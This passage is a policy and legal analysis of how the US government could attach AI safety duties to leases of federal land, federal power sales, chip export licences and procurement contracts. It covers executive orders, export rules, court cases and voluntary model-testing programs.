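| (v) Evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the federal AI Safety Institute to "facilitate" research on models and evaluations of their risks | No tests, schedule or deadline |
| (vi) Investors | Report who finances the work and limit the role of anyone the department considers a security risk | Up to the department |
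| (vii) National security | Join regular assessments of models and offer the government access to them at market rates or better | A price limit, but no schedule |
| (viii) Small firms | Plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups | A plan only |
| (ix) Other clean energy | Explore sources such as geothermal power and uses for waste heat | Exploration only |
| (x) Chips | Buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for use | Share to come later |

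The AI safety duties are clauses (iv) and (v) and the assessments in clause (vii). Clause (vi) also protects models to some extent by keeping hostile investors away from them. The rest is energy and industrial policy, some of it far more exact than the safety duties. An inspector could have compared a tenant's electricity use with its clean supply for any hour of the year, but could not have checked the security of its model weights until the Commerce Department chose the standards.

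Clause (iv) was usefully broad, covering weights that anyone developed, modified, used or stored at the site, as well as those acquired in the course of work there. A developer could not have avoided it by training a model on private land and then running it on the federal site. The clause did not cover models with no connection to the site, which kept the duty closely tied to the benefit and made it easier to defend.

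The evaluation clause was weaker than it looked in summaries. It applied only to companies that owned or operated the data center. A developer renting computers there would not have had to sign the memorandum, even though it would have covered the developer's models and the developer was the party with access to them. The clause also did not require access before release, which is the second duty in the example lease, or give the government any power to act on a bad result. The order did not require tenants to report AI incidents or publish safety frameworks either.

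Section 4(i) might have been the strictest provision. It required the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaches. The regulations had to include the high-impact security standards of the program that approves cloud services for federal use. The Energy Department would then have imposed the same requirements on its sites, as far as the law allowed. Section 4(i) refers to 4(g)(iv), a criterion for choosing bidders, but the intended reference is almost certainly 4(h)(iv), the security clause.

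Summaries of the order can misstate its lease terms, as happened with labor standards. The White House's list of lease obligations, as the American Public Power Association reproduced it, included high labor standards and prevailing wages. The order itself made these part of bidders' plans and a criterion for choosing among bidders, but none of its ten lease terms mentions them. A promise on wages would have bound the bidder only if the department had copied it into the lease.

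The departments had to require each of the ten terms only "as appropriate", and only as far as their legal authority, national security and the public interest allowed. The terms never applied to any winner at the Energy Department's sites, because President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the department opened its first competition in September.

### What federal landlords have asked for since

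The Energy Department held four competitions that autumn. Perkins Coie dates the first, for Idaho National Laboratory, to September 9, followed by Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River on September 30. Paducah came last, and the department linked that offer to executive orders on AI leadership, energy and faster permits in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). At Oak Ridge, it judged bids on technological readiness, finances, and plans for regulation and permits, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues RFP for AI Data Centers and Energy Projects*.

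Some security terms survived the change of policy. MeriTalk reports that one of the department's requests required bidders to provide "cybersecurity compliance" and meet sustainability measures. The Oak Ridge request also barred "entities of concern" and made bidders disclose their foreign connections, much like the old order's clause on investors. These terms could make model weights harder to steal, since a hostile owner could use its position to get access to them. But a general promise to comply with cybersecurity rules is much less specific than a named standard for protecting weights, and published descriptions of the four competitions do not mention model evaluations.

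The Air Force offered land at five bases in October 2025 and gave bidders a month to reply, according to the Department of Defense's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025). It expected the data centers to serve mainly commercial customers. An Air Force unit that wanted to use one would negotiate an agreement separate from the lease, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. Doran and colleagues note that the strict federal rules on cybersecurity, incident reports and audits normally come with government purchases. A tenant with only private customers therefore takes on those rules only if the lease includes them.

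The Army was more open about its aims. Its January 2026 notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers*, offered 50-year leases at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, with the stated objective of maximizing the Army's financial return. The notice contains no duty concerning AI models, although the full terms were in an attached sample lease. Bidders had to submit plans for expanding their power supply within five years and for saving water, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships.

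Two terms in the notice would help someone drafting an AI duty. A company that bid accepted the Army's sample lease and could not negotiate its main clauses afterwards. The Army could therefore have bound every winner to a clause on securing model weights by putting it in the sample. The tenant also had to obey all applicable federal, state and local laws, including later amendments. If Congress passed a frontier AI law that applied to work at the site, a breach of that law could also be a breach of the lease.

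In March, the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway, according to *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Neither company trains frontier models, so a duty to protect model weights would need a flow-down clause, as at Paducah.

The Army's third round opened on November 19, 2026, with land at nine bases. The Army is giving priority to power plants, so a company can propose a plant alone or with a data center, but the Army will reject a data center alone. The leases would run for 25 years, half the length of the January offer, with a possible extension, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026). Under the terms described in J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), the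 plant must be able to restore power to the base within an hour of a grid failure, and tenants must return at least as much water as they use and restore the land before they leave.

The November terms also include the closest thing to the example lease's first duty. The Army's first preference is for hardened, isolated campuses built to ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for buildings that handle the most sensitive secrets. An inspector can check walls, locks and access lists against this standard. However, the Army wants it for Top Secret government work, and a bidder can instead propose an ordinary large AI facility, the Army's second preference. ICD 705 also deals mainly with intruders and eavesdropping, and would do less to stop an employee with legitimate access or a hacker who reached the weights over a network that the developer itself had connected.

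The other reported terms of the November offer concern power, water and the base's resilience. The Army will accept proposals until January 18, 2027. In its January notice, the Army reserved the right to change the terms at any time. If the new solicitation includes the same provision, the Army could still add a duty to protect commercial models before anyone signs.

### The Boulder City data center

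The first data center that BLM approved shows how a condition can fail because the benefit it is attached to is legally unsound. In 2023, the bureau granted a company a right-of-way for a solar farm on about 80 acres near Boulder City, Nevada. In November 2025, the company applied to build a data center there instead. BLM approved the change on June 26, 2026, without a new environmental assessment or public comment, according to the Center for Biological Diversity and Sierra Club's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026). The bureau's announcement, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, cites the July 2025 order that replaced Biden's. Neither document mentions a safety duty concerning AI models.

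The Boulder City Council voted unanimously to appeal, as Solis reported in *Boulder City Council seeks to stop data center on BLM land* (2026), and the two environmental groups filed their own appeal. On September 1, the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in the Interior Department, suspended the approval. BLM had treated the data center as substantially the same as the solar farm, and the board found that the opponents would probably win on that point. Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) notes that the board considered the national priority for AI infrastructure and then applied the environmental test it uses for pipelines. The developer's voluntary promises to limit the project's impact helped its case but could not replace a proper assessment.

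The board did not decide whether BLM can use a right-of-way for a data center at all. Groetzinger (2026), writing for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, argues in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that it probably can't. FLPMA lists the uses of a right-of-way, and data centers are not among them. BLM would have to rely on a catch-all for other facilities "in the public interest", and Groetzinger argues that a data center mainly benefits private industry.

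The point about private benefit is not very convincing on its own, because private companies own most pipelines and solar farms too. The comparison with section 302 leases is stronger, because Congress gave BLM a separate instrument for commercial uses, and the bureau already uses it for marinas and equipment yards. BLM could avoid most of the dispute by offering a lease. Attaching conditions would also be more straightforward in a lease, though FLPMA would still be a poor basis for duties about AI models.

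Weeks after the suspension, BLM asked the board to set aside the approval so that the bureau could reconsider it. On December 2, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as proposed. If BLM had attached the example lease's duties to this right-of-way, there would have been no data center for them to apply to. The bureau has at least 16 more proposals, according to Groetzinger, including a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho, so the choice of instrument will come up again.

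The project's right-of-way would also have lasted only 27.5 years, while the developer planned to run the data center for at least 50, a mismatch any drafter should look for. Duties attached to the first grant would have ended with it. BLM could have written better ones at renewal, but by then it would have been bargaining over a building that already existed.

### Selling federal power

A frontier developer that builds on private land may still want federal electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, supplies most of its power through local utilities in Tennessee and neighboring states, and sells some directly to large customers. In November 2024, its board approved 150 MW for the Memphis data center of xAI, the developer of Grok. The local utility needed TVA's approval because the request exceeded 100 MW. TVA therefore had an opportunity to set terms for a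 frontier developer, although xAI had another source of power in the gas turbines it was running at the site.

The TVA Act of 1933 lets the board sign contracts for up to 20 years and include terms it considers necessary or desirable to carry out the Act's purposes. The board can make a contract voidable if the buyer breaks those terms. The Act's purposes include national defense. In 1933 that meant federal plants in Alabama built to make nitrates for explosives, but the wording is general enough to support an argument for terms that require buyers to guard model weights. It would be much harder to argue for terms that require them to publish safety frameworks.

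Other parts of the Act make an AI duty harder to impose. Section 11 treats sales to industry as secondary to supplying homes and farms cheaply, so the terms for industrial customers are meant to serve that goal. Under section 12, TVA's contracts with public distributors must require them to sell power without discrimination between consumers of the same class. If TVA told the Memphis utility to charge a developer more for refusing to let the government evaluate its models, while a cryptocurrency mine with the same pattern of use paid the normal rate, the developer would have a strong complaint. A utility can usually justify a separate class for large data centers because their demand affects the cost of supplying everyone, but it would struggle to justify one for developers that decline safety tests.

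The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells power from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest, has even less room to impose AI duties. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 forbids it to sell directly to new industrial customers. It must offer public utilities and cooperatives the power they need beyond what they generate themselves. A data center would buy from one of those utilities, so Bonneville would have to put an AI duty in its contract with the utility and require the utility to pass it on to the data center. Bonneville could not simply refuse to supply a utility that objected, and its contracts must ensure that utilities resell the power at reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates.

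The benefit is also smaller than the region's reputation for cheap hydropower suggests. Under the 1980 Act, a new facility that adds 10 average megawatts or more to a utility's demand within a year counts as a "new large single load", and Bonneville charges a higher rate for its power. The 500 MW data center in the example lease would far exceed that threshold. Its owner would have little reason to accept expensive safety duties for electricity priced close to what other sellers charge.

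State law also constrains local utilities, which must generally serve everyone in their area who will pay and follow reasonable rules. American courts have usually refused to let a utility withhold service to settle an unrelated dispute. A utility can require a data center to pay for new lines or cut its use when power is short, because both conditions concern the supply of electricity, but the contents of the customer's models are unrelated to that supply. Where a project uses both federal land and federal power, as one could at Oak Ridge in TVA's territory, the agency should put AI safety duties in the lease and limit the power contract to terms about electricity.

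## Attaching duties to chip export licences

Federal law forbids anyone to send the most advanced AI chips to certain countries without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The government can attach conditions to that license. Because it does not own the chips that Nvidia and AMD sell abroad, it can impose these conditions only where a license is required. A chip that travels from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Texas needs no American export license, whatever its owner trains on it.

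### What the export statute allows

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4813, the Commerce Secretary can require licenses, impose "conditions or restrictions" on the Americans and foreigners who use them, and suspend or revoke them. Breaking a license condition is an offense, whereas breaking a lease is usually only a breach of contract. The civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, so the maximum on a $500 million chip order is $1 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

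BIS can also act quickly. Section 4821 of the 2018 Act, in the text on govinfo, exempts export-control decisions from notice and comment and from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets people ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision. This exemption is broader than the one for military and foreign affairs functions, so BIS doesn't need to rely on the narrower one. The section's two exceptions mainly protect companies facing civil penalties, which still get a hearing. BIS could therefore put a model-security clause in a license with much less legal risk than a landlord agency would face with the same clause in a lease.

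Courts can still hear claims that a condition violates the Constitution or that an agency exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court made the second kind of claim very hard to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), which requires the challenger to show that the agency did something a statute specifically prohibits.

The conditions are still supposed to serve the Act's purposes, which are national security and foreign policy. Section 4812 requires, among other things, protecting American technological advances from unauthorized transfer to foreigners. A duty to guard model weights fits that requirement very well. A duty to test whether a model can help build weapons fits too, at least if people abroad will be able to use the model. The example lease's duty to publish a safety framework has little to do with exports, although a developer would struggle to get a court to strike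 it down on that ground alone.

### Security terms for data centers abroad

In October 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" program to data centers. BIS vets a company once, and suppliers can then ship chips to its approved sites without a separate license for each order. In return, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the company lists its customers and explains its physical security, its network, its rules on staff access and how much computing power each use needs. It also agrees to on-site reviews by American officials and reports every six months on its stock of chips, their uses and its customers. BIS also considers whether the host country's government has given assurances about safe and secure use.

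BIS planned to write the exact conditions into each approval letter. In January 2025 it added a standard list as part of the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the next administration declined to enforce and later rescinded. The list is still useful to anyone drafting a security duty, because it is far more exact than "adequate" cybersecurity. The text published by BIS covers four kinds of protection:

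- **Buildings.** Server areas can't have windows. Each site needs either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- **Networks.** Data centers must meet FedRAMP High, the federal cloud-security standards that Executive Order 14141 also called for, plus nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor has to certify this every year.
- **Staff.** The company must vet everyone who can enter unescorted and exclude people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also needs a program to detect insider threats.
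- **Records.** The company must count its chips for BIS every six months, report thefts and losses in transit within 30 days, and keep records for five years.

The rules for model weights are even stricter. A company must store the weights of the most advanced closed models on devices that no other organization uses. It must also work out how much data each connection to those devices needs to send, and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the company can offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

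If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief would need a steady 63 kilobytes per second to copy them in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). Any connection with a higher cap would need the narrow interface. An inspector can check this with a calculator and the company's network settings, so the rule could serve as the named standard in the example lease.

Nobody knows how well these terms would have worked. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave companies a year from publication to meet the main security requirements, but after four months the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a newer model, and took comments until September 2026 on draft guidance for securing AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a memo from the law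 firm Wiley, says the final version may be included in government contracts.

Only one paragraph of the January 2025 list dealt directly with developing models. It barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models without permission outside the United States and a group of close allies. They could fine-tune such a model elsewhere using no more than 25% of the computing operations used in the original training. The paragraph restricted only where companies trained models. The list didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, give evaluators access to it or report that it had behaved dangerously.

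### Approvals for the Gulf, China and Southeast Asia

The new administration approved large projects one at a time instead of enforcing the diffusion rule. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the companies G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements. Export law keeps most licensing information confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the January 2025 list.

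In May 2025, the Emirati government had also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It further promised to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home, but that investment does not help keep chips in Abu Dhabi secure.

The terms for China are public because BIS put them in a rule. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licenses for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain conditions. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that the computing power shipped there is at most half of what American customers have received in the same product. An independent American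 laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and describe its physical security.

One of these conditions applies when the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. This is meant to keep the models away from the Chinese military. It would make little difference to a Chinese developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself, since the rule doesn't require the developer to test that model.

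| | Data center program, October 2024 | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | China rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Site security and American inspections | Detailed building and transport security | Laboratory tests and a cap on volume |
| Model weights | No separate standard | Named standards, checked every year | Limits on passing them on |
| People | Rules on staff access | Staff vetting and an insider-threat program | Screening of customers |
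| Reporting | Every six months | Every six months, with thefts in transit within 30 days | Supply and customer data with the application |
| How companies develop models | Only a report on how they use the computing power | Only limits on where they train the largest models | Nothing |

Another gap is that a Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. BIS tried to close this gap in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license to supply a data center anywhere that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, with comments open until January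 19, 2027.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption makes sense in a rule meant to stop smuggling, but it gives up leverage over frontier developers. An American developer can get chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, so BIS has no license to which it could attach a duty to protect the weights stored there. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so an official who wanted to narrow the exemption would have to persuade people outside BIS.

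### A share of the sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China, in exchange for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government expected the money but had not published a regulation requiring it. The government had still not published one in December, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States.

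The 2018 Act itself poses a serious problem for the 15% payment. Section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. If officials will approve an application only when the company agrees to pay, the payment is surely connected with their consideration of it, though the government could argue that the ban covers only charges for handling paperwork, not a share of later sales. Congress has also shown that it can authorize license fees when it wants them, since export law in the 1970s listed them as a tool for pressing other countries to lift restrictions on their own supplies. Because the ban is a specific prohibition, a court could enforce it despite the Act's restrictions on judicial review.

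The Constitution's Export Clause raises a separate objection. It says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports. The government had called it a fee for using ports, but the tax rose with the value of the cargo, which has little to do with how much a ship uses a port. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect. A company would pay $150 million on $1 billion of chip sales and $300 million on $2 billion, even if BIS did no more work on the larger application.

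The government's better reply is that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and if they go straight from Asia to China, they are arguably never "exported from any State". It could also reply that the companies agreed to pay, but that isn't very persuasive, because a company would agree to almost any tax if the alternative were losing the whole market.

The 25% payment took the form of a tariff rather than a license condition. In the same week as the January 2026 license rule, which doesn't mention a payment, the President imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and similar chips. He did so under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security. China-bound chips incur the tariff because the license rule routes them through the United States. BIS will normally deny a license to ship them from another country, and the laboratory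 tests have to take place in the United States.

This tariff is much harder to attack under the fee ban, since customs officers collect the money on an import and BIS collects nothing on the licence application. The Constitution also allows taxes on imports. But the geographical reply no longer works, because the chips now leave from an American state. The tariff exempts chips that will stay in American data centers, so those passing through to China are among the main ones left to tax. A challenger could fairly call that an export tax collected at import. The argument would be difficult to win, because judges would have to look past the tariff's form to its practical effect.

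Courts have not properly tested either payment, partly because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences. The tariff may not have raised much money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

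Even if both payments were lawful, they would be poor conditions. Nvidia's paying 25% doesn't make an H200 in China any less dangerous to the United States, and if the chip isn't dangerous, the government has little national security reason to demand the money. A payment also gives officials a financial reason to approve more sales, when under the statute they are supposed to judge the danger. The laboratory tests cost exporters money too, but they help BIS confirm that a shipment contains the chips it approved.

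If BIS made a license depend on a government evaluation of a developer's models, the fee ban would probably prevent it from billing the developer for the work. The January 2026 rule avoids this problem because exporters hire the laboratories themselves. BIS could similarly require a developer to hire an independent evaluator with no financial stake in the result.

### Developers that train at home

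An export license has no value to a developer that trains and runs its models in the United States, just as the federal lease had no value to Dogwood.

Even when a frontier developer expands abroad, another company may hold the export license. The applicant is often the chip seller, and the data center may belong to a local operator. For example, OpenAI plans to use a large campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. A duty to protect OpenAI's weights there would need a flow-down clause, as it would on federal land.

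BIS has tried to reach further into a company's business. Several of the January 2025 terms applied to an approved company together with its parents and subsidiaries. An American company that wanted approval covering many countries at once had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, so its permission to build abroad depended on what it did at home. A drafter could use the same kind of condition to require safety tests on every model the company trains, wherever it trains them. But only companies with big foreign plans would accept, and the less the duty has to do with the exported chips, the weaker its link to the purposes of the Act.

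Controls on model weights would reach more developers. The diffusion rule required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, so it could have affected a company that trained in Texas and wanted to serve customers from a data center in India. The 2018 Act also covers transfers to foreigners inside the United States, so a future rule could perhaps require a license before certain foreign employees got access to the weights. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights along with most of the diffusion rule, so the government has lost this leverage for now.

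The Act does regulate some conduct within the United States. Section 4812 covers the activities of Americans, "wherever located", relating to biological weapons, missiles and a few other specific dangers. Under section 4813, the Commerce Secretary can notify a particular company that it needs a license for an activity that may support such weapons. BIS could try to argue that releasing a model able to guide someone through making a biological weapon counts as such support, and then attach testing duties to the license.

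That would be a bold reading of a law aimed at people who supply weapons programs. It would also create the kind of model licensing that Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out. Openly published models would be even harder to cover, because section 4813 also stops BIS from controlling items protected by an older emergency-powers law, including many published materials.

Congress has focused mainly on foreign access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add to the statute a power to control foreigners' use of American chips over the internet. Like the November rule, it is aimed at customers in countries such as China and would not affect an American company training in its own data center. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate's September draft would cover that company, but by regulating it directly rather than through a license it could decline.

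## Attaching duties to government purchases

A developer that needs no federal land and trains its models domestically may still want to sell to the government. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the major frontier developers were all federal suppliers in June 2026 and wanted more federal business. The government can therefore use purchase contracts to impose duties on companies that conditions on land or licenses would not reach. However, courts disagree about which duties a President may put into federal contracts.

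### What the procurement statutes allow

An agency can set terms for the products it buys without the President's help. Federal law lets it put restrictive conditions in a request for bids, but only to the extent that its needs require them or another law authorizes them. A company that thinks a condition is too restrictive can protest to the Government Accountability Office before bids are due.

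The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President set contract terms for all agencies at once. The Act is meant to provide an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing, and the President may prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Courts have asked whether a contract duty has a nexus to economy and efficiency.

The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had ordered companies seeking contracts above $5 million to certify that they were following his voluntary limits on wage and price increases. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order because lower prices across the economy would reduce the government's bills. The court let the President judge that the order would save money overall, even if the government sometimes had to pass over the cheapest bidder. It also warned that the Act did not give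 the President a "blank check".

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labor law allows employers to hire permanent replacements, and the President could not use contracts to take that freedom away. A contract clause that saves the government money can still be unlawful if it conflicts with another statute. If Congress passes a frontier AI law, drafters will have to check their testing clauses against it.

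The nexus test became much less predictable after President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish work on time and at lower cost. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing system and does not let a President manage the health of contractors' staff. The Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency or President needs clear permission from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit sided with the government but vacated its decision after Biden revoked the mandate.

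Courts split differently over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit allowed it in 2024, accepting that better-paid workers might do better work, and the Fifth Circuit allowed it in 2025. The Ninth Circuit rejected it, holding that the Act's statement of purpose gives the President no power by itself. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits each allowed one of the two orders and rejected the other. The disagreement remains because the Supreme Court declined to hear the Tenth Circuit case and President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025.

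### A clause requiring tests before release

A President could order agencies to buy AI only from vendors that test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. If the duty covers only the models that agencies buy, it should be upheld in any of these courts. A model that leaks data or attacks the network it runs on costs the agency money, so requiring a tested model is much like requiring a truck with inspected brakes.

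A duty to test every model the vendor releases to anyone is harder to defend. The government could argue that criminals will use untested public models to attack federal networks, which are expensive to repair. *Kahn* does not rule out that argument, since wage restraint across the economy was also only indirectly connected to any particular purchase. But the Sixth and Ninth Circuits would probably view the duty as a safety policy for the whole industry, which the Act does not authorize. The Fifth Circuit might treat the duty as a major question.

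A drafter can avoid most of this difficulty because AI vendors usually sell the government the same underlying model they sell everyone else. A clause could require tests on "each model supplied under this contract, and each successor, before its first release to any customer". The requirement would be tied to what the agency buys but still cover most of the vendor's important public releases. It would not cover models the vendor never offers to the government, including those it uses only internally.

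Agencies are also limited in the duties they can attach when they buy commercial products. Tillipman's *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) explains that the federal purchasing rules steer agencies toward the terms other customers accept. An agency normally needs a statute or an approved waiver to add terms that are inconsistent with customary commercial practice. The leading developers already test their models, so a testing duty could count as customary, but a duty to give government evaluators access to every new model probably couldn't.

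The first three duties in the example lease would work in a purchase contract, some more easily than others. An agency that relies on a model has a good reason to want its weights protected, because a thief could study them for weaknesses to exploit, and an equally good reason to want incident reports. Evaluator access is easy to justify for the model the agency buys. The fourth duty, publishing a safety framework, is less closely tied to the purchase, because the vendor could give the agency a private copy.

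### Three routes into a contract

Tillipman describes three ways a federal AI policy can become a condition of doing business with the government. The most formal is a statute, such as Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, other large buyers began asking for the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than two versions. As a result, the law changed much of the commercial market without regulating private sales.

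The second route starts with an executive order, which the White House budget office and the agencies turn into contract clauses. Agencies can amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal purchasing rulebook, or approve a "deviation" that lets them depart from it immediately. With deviations, the process can take about a month. President Trump signed Executive Order 14398, on diversity programs that the administration considers discriminatory, on March 26, 2026. The resulting clause went into new solicitations from April 27 under deviations approved by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys many products for civilian agencies.

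This route may not be fast. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from its public comment requirements, but a separate procurement law normally requires public comment on purchasing policies that impose significant costs on contractors. Such a policy cannot take effect until 60 days after publication unless urgent circumstances justify a temporary waiver. If a drafter uses a deviation to avoid the wait and the clause is expensive, a contractor is likely to raise this law.

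The third route is informal. An agency can give bidders credit for taking part in federal model testing, or consider it when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. A prime contractor, the company that signs with the agency, can require its suppliers to take part too. Agencies have reason to rely on a central test because few of their purchasing staff could assess a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, and buyers don't want to have chosen a model that later causes a major breach.

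The duties can reach a developer that never signs a federal contract. Dogwood, the invented developer that had no use for federal land, might sell its model to a software company that serves the Treasury. If a flow-down clause in the software company's contract requires tested models, Dogwood has to test its model or lose that customer. But the software company may be much smaller than Dogwood, and Tillipman doubts that such a vendor could force terms on its main supplier or check its compliance. The clause works better if the agency also asks the developer directly for proof.

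### From extra points to a minimum requirement

Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100, with 90 points for price and quality and 10 for taking part in federal model testing.

| | Price and quality | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Cedar | 82 | 0 | 82 |

Alder wins with a worse offer. Cedar and every other serious bidder join the testing program before the next competition. The 10 points then no longer affect who wins, and the agency can make testing a pass/fail requirement without losing any bidder it wants. Cedar can no longer compete without being tested, even though nobody has ordered it to join the program.

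Tillipman describes two such cases. One is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 as a budget office memo telling agencies how to approve cloud services. A provider could go through one security assessment and offer the result to every agency. Agencies came to rely on the program, so a provider without FedRAMP approval had trouble selling to any of them. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022.

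The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took longer. A 2010 executive order set up common rules for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon later required contractors with such information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but it relied largely on contractors to report their own compliance. It announced CMMC in 2020 to check that compliance. Contractors objected to the cost, and in 2021 the Pentagon cut the scheme from five levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. The current CMMC clause began appearing in contracts in November 2025, 15 years after the original order.

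These histories support Tillipman's view that a federal security framework can outlast the administration that created it. They don't show that most do, because both frameworks lasted. In 2022 the budget office told agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to secure development practices, but it withdrew the instruction in January 2026 and left the choice to each agency. FedRAMP probably lasted partly because it saved agencies and vendors from repeating the same work, whereas the software attestation was mostly an extra form. A model-testing program is more likely to last if agencies can reuse its results.

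### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

The government had a testing program before it issued an order on covered frontier models. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when the center reported more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. In March 2026 the center also agreed to support testing for USAi, GSA's platform for agencies to try AI products. The agreements with developers cover much of what the example lease's second duty would require, but a developer can leave the program.

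President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

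The 30 days therefore run before the first limited release rather than the public one. The order sets no minimum, so a single day of access would satisfy it. The order also covers only cyber capabilities. It would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The order's disclaimer of licensing, in section 3(c), covers only what that section authorizes, so it does not rule out the government holding back a model under other powers. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including those to buy products and control exports. Under the same section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A bidder rejected for skipping the voluntary tests could protest the terms of the competition but could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

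The disclaimer came out of a dispute over this risk. The White House canceled an earlier signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, some of whom feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The version signed 12 days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

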